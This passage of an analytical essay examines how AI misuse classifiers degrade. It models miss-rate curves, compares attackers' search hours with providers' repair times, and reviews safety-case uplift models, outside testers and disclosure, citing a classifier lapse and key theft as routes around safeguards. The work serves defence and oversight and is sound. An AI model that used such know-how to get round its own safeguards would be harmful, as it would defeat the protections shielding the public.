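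One case in the threat report shows the limits of a ban. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. It was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and to write a report on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which cut off Claude's help with design and programming, but the finished platform could keep running because it used local models.

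The effect of such a ban depends on how much worse the local model is at the task. The consultant apparently thought Claude was worth using for the difficult engineering but that a local model was good enough for the daily reports. For work that a local model does well enough, a stronger classifier on Claude may only make attackers switch sooner. The provider can then no longer see their attempts or use them to improve its classifiers.

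## Can the decay be forecast?

To predict how well today's misuse classifier will work in a year, a provider needs a curve for the rising miss rate, a measure that tracks whatever is causing the rise, and a schedule of repairs. Published measurements give a rough idea of the curve. But elapsed time may not track the cause, and few providers publish a repair schedule.

### Many curves through two points

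The most useful endpoints come from Piet and colleagues, whose fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A straight line through these points rises by

(5.5 − 0.2) / 9 ≈ 0.59 percentage points a month

and reaches 10.8% at month 18. An exponential curve through the same points multiplies the miss rate by 27.5 every nine months, so it doubles about every 1.9 months. At month 18 it gives 0.2% × 27.5² ≈ 151%, which is impossible, because a detector can't miss more jailbreaks than there are.

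That rules out the exponential as a long-term forecast, but it could still describe the first nine months. An S-shaped (logistic) curve looks almost exponential while the miss rate is low and levels off before 100%. The miss rate might also rise quickly at first and then flatten, for example in proportion to the square root of time. All four curves pass through both points:

| Curve | Average over the nine months | Month 12 | Month 18 |
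|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 3.7% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Straight line | 2.9% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| S-shaped | 1.6% | 15% | 63% |
| Exponential | 1.6% | 17% | 151% |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. The measured average of 4.2% fits the straight line and the flattening curve better than the two curves that start slowly. But its margin of error of two percentage points comes from training the detector ten times on the same prompts, so it doesn't account for chance in which jailbreaks became popular in 2023.

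The exponential forecast is also unreliable because it depends heavily on whether one jailbreak was missed in the starting month. At around 390 jailbreaks a month, the starting miss rate of 0.2% is about one miss. A second miss would have made it about 0.5%. The straight-line forecast for month 18 would hardly change, at 10.5%, but the exponential forecast would fall from 151% to about 60%.

### Adding repairs

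Now suppose the miss rate follows the straight line, but the provider retrains the detector every month and each time brings the rate back to 0.2%. The rate climbs to about 0.8% by the end of each month and then drops. If *r* is the monthly rise and *T* is the number of months between repairs,

average miss rate = 0.2% + *r* × *T* / 2

With monthly repairs this is 0.2 + 0.59 / 2, or about 0.5%.

This is only an illustration. It assumes that every new version starts at 0.2% and gets worse at the same steady pace, that retraining takes no time, and that jailbreaks keep changing as they did in 2023, without anyone adapting to the detector. If each version instead takes three weeks to prepare, it is three weeks out of date when it ships, and the average rises to about 0.9%.

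The choice of curve still matters, but in a different way:

| Time between repairs | Exponential | Straight line | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Three months | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Nine months | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The exponential curve gave the worst forecast for month 18, but here it gives the lowest miss rates because it is nearly flat at first. A provider that repairs its classifier often therefore needs to know how fast the classifier gets worse in the first few weeks, and can mostly ignore the forecast for month 18.

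Piet and colleagues' results were at least as good as the illustration. When they retrained their detector monthly on its own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the last month of the data. That is about one miss, whereas a rate of 0.5% would mean two and 1.4% would mean five. Retraining added new examples to the old ones, so later versions may have recognised more kinds of jailbreak and got worse more slowly. However, monthly retraining barely helped a detector that started with only a week of human-labelled data, so a repair won't always restore the original miss rate.

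### Hours of probing as the clock

Months are a reasonable unit for forecasting decay from drift but a poor one for adaptive evasion, which depends on how much attackers probe the classifier. A classifier may fail in a day if thousands of people attack it, but attackers gain no new information from a year in which nobody probes it.

Suppose attackers need 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, about the total that participants spent on Anthropic's public challenge. A hundred people who each probe for an hour a day would need a little over five weeks, and ten thousand would need about nine hours. The classifier is equally strong in both cases, but a forecast in months that assumed a hundred attackers would be wrong by a factor of 100 if there were ten thousand.

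Measuring effort also makes it possible to compare attackers with defenders. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, distinguish between the effort an attacker needs to degrade a classifier and the time a defender takes to notice and retrain it. If attackers start a new search after every repair, and each search takes about as long as the last,

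share of time with a working jailbreak = repair time / (search time + repair time)

If attackers take 5.3 weeks to find a jailbreak and the provider takes three weeks to repair the classifier, attackers have a working jailbreak 36% of the time. If ten times as many people are probing, the share rises to 85%. The provider can bring it back to 36% by making jailbreaks ten times harder to find or by repairing the classifier ten times faster.

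The decay is hard to forecast because hardly anyone observes how much effort attackers put in. Even in a paid programme, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants to report how long they had spent developing each jailbreak. They counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their requests refused. This was meant to exclude people who were using the access for something else, but it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to avoid most refusals. Real attackers don't report their hours, and a provider can't see the time they spend practising on an open-weight model.

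An hour also isn't a fixed unit of effort, because better tools let an attacker try more in the same time. FAR.AI avoids this by measuring the cost of an attack in dollars. But according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its figures aren't market prices and measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own toolkit. With that toolkit, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true, since whoever found that jailbreak may have used a different method or spent more.

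Extrapolating attack effort from two measurements is also unreliable. In AISI's tests of biological safeguards, the time needed to get past the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between models released six months apart. Over the next six months, the same increase in hours would bring it to about 14 hours, while growth by the same factor would bring it to about 290 hours.

The most serious objection is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. If somebody spends 3,700 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it on a forum, the next person needs a few minutes to use it. Geary and Gouk's simulated agents likewise learned much faster by pooling their verdicts than any of them could have alone. Effort is therefore a good way to estimate when the first break will come, but a poor guide to how much protection remains afterwards.

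### Gradual loss and sudden failure

Two classifiers with the same miss rate can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can get past them. Suppose each misses 50 out of 1,000 jailbreak attempts in a month, a miss rate of 5%. The first misses 50 unrelated jailbreaks, each of which works only occasionally. The second misses 50 copies of one jailbreak that always works, so anyone who obtains it can get past that classifier every time.

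Averages can make sudden failures look gradual. If 100 classifiers each have a 10% chance per month of failing completely, about 90 will still work after one month and about 53 after six. Their average performance would fall gradually, even though each failure was sudden.

The 2023 jailbreak data can't show which kind of loss is more common. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat jailbreak's first appearance to the day it had the most votes, and discarded its earlier votes. A jailbreak that had been spreading for two months therefore enters the data at the height of its popularity. This is a sensible way to simulate what people might have used, but it removes the period in which a provider could have watched the jailbreak spread.

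Confidence scores are more informative. Piet and colleagues recorded the fixed detector's lowest score for any jailbreak each day and found that it fell fairly slowly, much as Drebin's average score for malware did. Tracking these scores gives a provider some warning of a gradual decline in detection, but not of a new kind of attack that scores as harmless from its first use, as most of the unfamiliar automated attacks in their test probably did.

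To tell the two apart, a provider would need to record four things for every jailbreak it confirms:

- when it first worked
- what score the classifier gave it
- which version of the classifier was running
- how soon other accounts started using it

Many different jailbreaks scoring just below the threshold would suggest gradual loss, while a long quiet period followed by many accounts sending copies of the same jailbreak would suggest a sudden failure. Such data are scarce, which a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes partly to the pace of development, since models, safeguards and attacks all change while researchers are measuring them.

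A single report can also end access to a model, even if the classifier still works. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that red teamers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the release. On Thursday night Amazon called US officials to share a report on a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted the administration. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic couldn't check nationalities fast enough, so by Friday night it had suspended the model for everyone.

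There is no sign that the classifier got worse in those three days. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios's sources described this as a national security threat, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. A forecast of the miss rate would not have helped predict the shutdown, which depended on who saw the report and how seriously they took it.

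The episode gives one measurement of repair time. By 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are for others to find. The last two scores could help a provider estimate how long it has before a jailbreak does damage.

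### From red-team hours to risk

A missed jailbreak doesn't always lead to harm. Of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed, 43% didn't produce a harmful answer, and someone who does get a harmful answer may need dozens more before they can act on it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate harm from attackers' effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

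The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get answers, which the developer grades from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). For each red teamer, this produces a curve of how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Banning red teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

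The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the existing risk. For any version of the assistant, or for none,

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

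Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests to an unprotected assistant take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days, where *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for those *r* requests, as estimated from the red team's curves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year make an attempt, that each needs 40 answers and gets one a day, and that anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that evading the safeguards adds two days per answer.

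| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Unprotected assistant | 40 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Protected assistant | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |

The protected assistant adds 0.04 successes a year, compared with 0.29 for the unprotected one. The task is still possible with the safeguards in place, but most people give up before they finish. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 80 days disappear and the added risk eventually rises about sevenfold.

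The developer therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team looks for weaknesses, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, and the developer updates its risk estimate with each discovery. If the estimate is heading above an agreed threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Anthropic has a similar process for discovering jailbreaks. It now invites researchers to report possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, and it is creating a team to monitor important reports around the clock.

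To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their published example, novices who benefit from the jailbreak still need time to finish their projects. The risk therefore takes three months to cross the threshold, and a developer who responds within a month would be in time.

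### How much the safety case depends on its assumptions

The developer's month to respond begins when it notices the problem, so in the published example it has two months to discover the jailbreak. That seems achievable if someone posts the jailbreak publicly or uses it often enough to attract attention. It is less certain if a small group keeps the jailbreak private, because the red team may never find the same one.

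The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, which is probably its least realistic assumption. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, predicts that more people will try to evade safeguards as deployment goes on. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models people as weighing the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it, so more people try as the cost falls. A public jailbreak lowers that cost suddenly. If the risk climbs steadily from near zero, doubling the number of attempts would cut the three months to six weeks, and the developer would have only about two weeks to notice.

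Some harms don't take months. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A month is too long if a jailbreak helps someone find and exploit a software flaw within days. Their argument also covers only novices, not groups like the Russian espionage team in Anthropic's threat report.

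They call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious parameter values. A developer who makes every estimate pessimistic, however, may get constant warnings, and people will start to ignore them, as Axelsson expected of operators who face mostly false alarms.

Even so, the model is more useful than a curve fitted to miss rates because it shows which measurements would change the decision. In the published example, cutting the response time from a month to two weeks gives the developer only two more weeks to discover a jailbreak. If discovery takes four months, even an instant repair comes too late.

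The safety case's final claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's commitments and the observation that no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But one of Anthropic's own settings kept its biological-weapons classifiers off for contractors for about eleven months. The lapse didn't depend on anyone finding a jailbreak, so even a perfect estimate of the effort needed to find one would not have predicted it.

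## What secrecy hides from outsiders

After Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, users were diverted to a weaker model far less often. They couldn't tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or just more lenient. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on dangerous requests, but gave no miss rate. Outsiders are usually in this position. They see refusals, most of which concern harmless requests. Only the person who got through sees a miss, unless the company notices it later, so outsiders can't tell whether a hidden classifier is decaying.

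A hospital that builds a service on the model can't find out whether last year's protection still works. A researcher who tests it has to send harmful requests, which makes their account look like an attacker's. Regulators depend largely on the company's own assessment, which can be wrong even when the company believes it.

### How laboratories test secret antivirus rules

Antivirus vendors hide their signatures too, yet buyers can compare how much malware each product misses. Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain run the products on malware and on clean files, then count the errors. Because the laboratories need only the products' verdicts, they can report that a product missed, for example, 12 files in 1,000 without revealing which bytes its signatures match.

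Laboratories can measure decay by stopping a product's updates on a fixed date and testing it on malware that appeared later. AV-Comparatives called such tests "retrospective". Virus Bulletin compared how well a product detected malware from the weeks before it was submitted with how well it detected malware from the week after.

Suppose a frozen scanner misses 20 of 1,000 files from the week before the freeze and 40 of 1,000 from the week after. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 100 tests. With 100 files from each week, the same rates would mean two misses and then four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

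The test is only useful if the laboratory has the product that customers use. In 2015 all three laboratories withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 after finding that the version it had sent them was configured differently from the one most users had. An AI provider can create a similar mismatch without cheating. Anthropic, for example, warned that the classifiers in its public challenge were larger than the ones it deployed.

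Decay is harder for an outside laboratory to measure in a misuse classifier than in an antivirus scanner. The laboratory can stop a desktop scanner from updating by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but it can't stop a provider from updating a classifier on its own server. If the laboratory repeats a test after six months, it tests whichever version is running, perhaps under a different policy. Fresh test cases are also harder to get, because new malware appears every day, whereas an expert may need hours to find one new jailbreak. If the laboratory reuses its old jailbreaks, the provider may have kept them and trained against them, so the second test could show an improvement that doesn't extend to new attacks.

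### What government testers saw

Some testers get much more than a classifier's verdicts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary arrangement with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

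Anthropic gave the testers undeployed prototypes and models with protection ranging from none to full. They also got details of how the safeguards fit together, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests the classifiers should block. They could see the classifiers' scores too, which are much more informative than just knowing whether a request was blocked. If one change to a request moves the score from 0.97 to 0.91 and another leaves it at 0.97, the classifier may still block both requests, but the tester knows which change to pursue.

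The institutes found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some individually but redesigned the safeguards in response to one, because a narrow repair would have left related attacks possible.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Some of that advantage may come from what AISI knows about the classifiers, and some from its experts' skill. Anthropic could separate the two by giving equally skilled teams different amounts of information about the classifiers and comparing how long they take to find jailbreaks. The comparison would also measure how much secrecy delays attackers.

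Anthropic described the types of weakness this work found, but gave no miss rates or hours of effort for successive versions. Readers can therefore tell that testing led to repairs, but not whether the last version was harder to beat than the first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar voluntary work with the two institutes.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

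When Anthropic announced these results in September 2025, its biological-weapons classifiers had already been off for about four months on its contractor platforms. An internal setting, rather than an attack, had disabled the classifiers and their logging, and the classifiers stayed off until April 2026.

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the contractors generated around 133 million exchanges during the lapse, or about 400,000 a day. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Anthropic also says an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red teamer.

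Because the system had logged no flags, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff using the same platforms. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red teaming. Anthropic reported finding no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring, but that finding relies on another classifier, which may also have missed something.

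Anyone who had compared the number of exchanges with the number of flags would have noticed from the missing flags that something was wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate that would produce about 66,000 flags from 133 million exchanges. This is only a rough guide, because contractors' traffic isn't ordinary and Anthropic was running other classifiers for much of the period.

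Antivirus users have an even simpler check, the EICAR test file, which is a short, harmless piece of text that antivirus products detect as malware by convention. If a scanner doesn't flag it, the scanner is probably off. An AI provider could regularly send a harmless request that its classifier should always block, through every route people use to reach the model. This test would catch a lapse like this one within a day, though it wouldn't show whether the classifier had become easier to evade.

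Anthropic published an earlier Risk Report in February 2026, during the lapse, when it didn't know its classifiers were off. A regulator reading that report could have relied on a "very low" risk rating that Anthropic has since raised to "low", as thezvi notes.

A smaller incident was easier to investigate because Anthropic had logs. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and concluded that the risk was low. thezvi infers from the two incidents that people who claim to have got past a classifier may well have gone around it without a jailbreak.

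### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who attacks a classifier only through the normal product can't find a lapse on another platform. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues more generally in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that risk depends on procedures as well as models, including whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo therefore argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

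In October 2026, Anthropic began giving such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to let outsiders judge safety evidence that is too sensitive to publish. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

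OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

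Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which the team has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right matters because a finding of no problems means little if readers don't know where the evaluators could look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week review.

| Tester | Access | What reaches the public |
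|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI at Anthropic | Prototype classifiers, their scores, internal documents and unprotected models | Anthropic's summary of the weaknesses found |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | METR's risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo's reports, including the limits on its work |
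| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of model behaviour | Transluce's findings on how good those tests are |

Apollo and Transluce are mainly studying whether models deceive people or undermine oversight, not whether misuse classifiers stop attackers. The consulting firm Accenture's work for Anthropic is more relevant because, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it includes testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

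Anthropic also pays Accenture for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Antivirus laboratories take vendors' money too, but they run the same test on many competing products, so a suspiciously generous result is easier to notice. Embedded evaluators ask different questions at each company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. They are especially important for decay, because measuring it requires running the same test at least twice.

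### False alarms that users can't check

Secrecy also makes it hard for honest users to dispute a refusal. When the Snort signature wrongly flagged ordinary email in 2016, anyone could read the rule and see why. A biologist whose question is rerouted to a weaker model can see that a biology classifier was responsible, but not which part of the question triggered it.

The biologist also can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company considers most of these refusals correct because the work could also help someone build a weapon, while a toxicologist developing a medicine would consider them all false alarms. A published false alarm rate therefore depends on who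 decides what counts as harmless.

Anthropic has reasons for being strict, since someone planning an attack could describe their work in the same terms as a legitimate researcher. Making some live vaccines requires growing the germ they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic knew that its launch settings would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

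Security work has the same problem, because Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers should block a hired tester as well as a criminal. They also catch ordinary programmers, and have done so more often since the repair that followed the June suspension. A programmer who hits a false alarm may reword the request several times to find out what went wrong, which can look like probing to the provider.

Exemption schemes help people who can prove who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos for security work. But a thief who steals an exempt customer's key can get past the classifiers without a jailbreak. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially those from exempt organisations.

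Anyone without an exemption can send feedback and hope the next version is better, and a banned user can appeal. An independent laboratory could do more for both groups by sending each provider the same few thousand harmless questions from medicine, biology and security every few months. It could then publish how many got refusals or weaker answers. The test wouldn't need jailbreaks, and its results would help attackers very little.

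### How much to disclose

The case for openness rests partly on Anthropic's experience. Outside testers found weaknesses that its staff hadn't, and public criticism in June 2026 made the company abandon hidden downgrades within two days. Disclosing the contractor lapse let other companies check for similar switches. The disclosure also improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, despite its embarrassing contents, because the company had revealed failures it could have kept quiet. Another argument for openness is Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a defence shouldn't depend on details that will probably leak.

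The main objection to disclosure is that some details save attackers work. Classifier scores and a list of the exact requests that were blocked helped government testers find weaknesses, and would help anyone else who had them. Critics sometimes accept this. For example, thezvi doubts one of Anthropic's arguments about deliberate tampering with its models, but doesn't want to give details in public.

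Facts about decay are mostly safer to publish. Suppose a provider announced that a classifier's miss rate on a fixed test had risen from 1% to 3% in six months. An attacker would learn that an attempt was more likely to succeed, but not what to send. A list of the jailbreaks that got through would be much more useful to the attacker, and the public doesn't need it to judge the trend.

Anthropic disclosed the contractor lapse in August, about four months after it ended. Had it announced the lapse in March, while it was still going on, attackers would have learned which jobs to apply for. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust a classifier to stop a new jailbreak within one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. A short delay before publication would therefore cover most repairs, and it could be extended for the hardest ones.

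When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes a rising miss rate may still look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Common disclosure rules would reduce that problem. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) calls for developers to publish summaries of their safety tests, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic accepts that transparency alone isn't enough. Its own February report is an example, since it came out during the lapse and gave the wrong rating.

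Developers can compromise by telling vetted testers more than they tell the public and letting the testers publish their conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of the February report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers where its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

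An outside reviewer with access to the private version of a report can correct a misleading public statement. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got METR's conclusion without the evidence. The complaint is fair, but without METR the public wouldn't have known that the two versions differed.

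The same arrangement could provide the missing data on how a single classifier version's performance changes over time. A vetted team would attack a provider's retired classifier versions, publish the miss rates and the hours the attacks took, and share the successful jailbreaks only with the provider.
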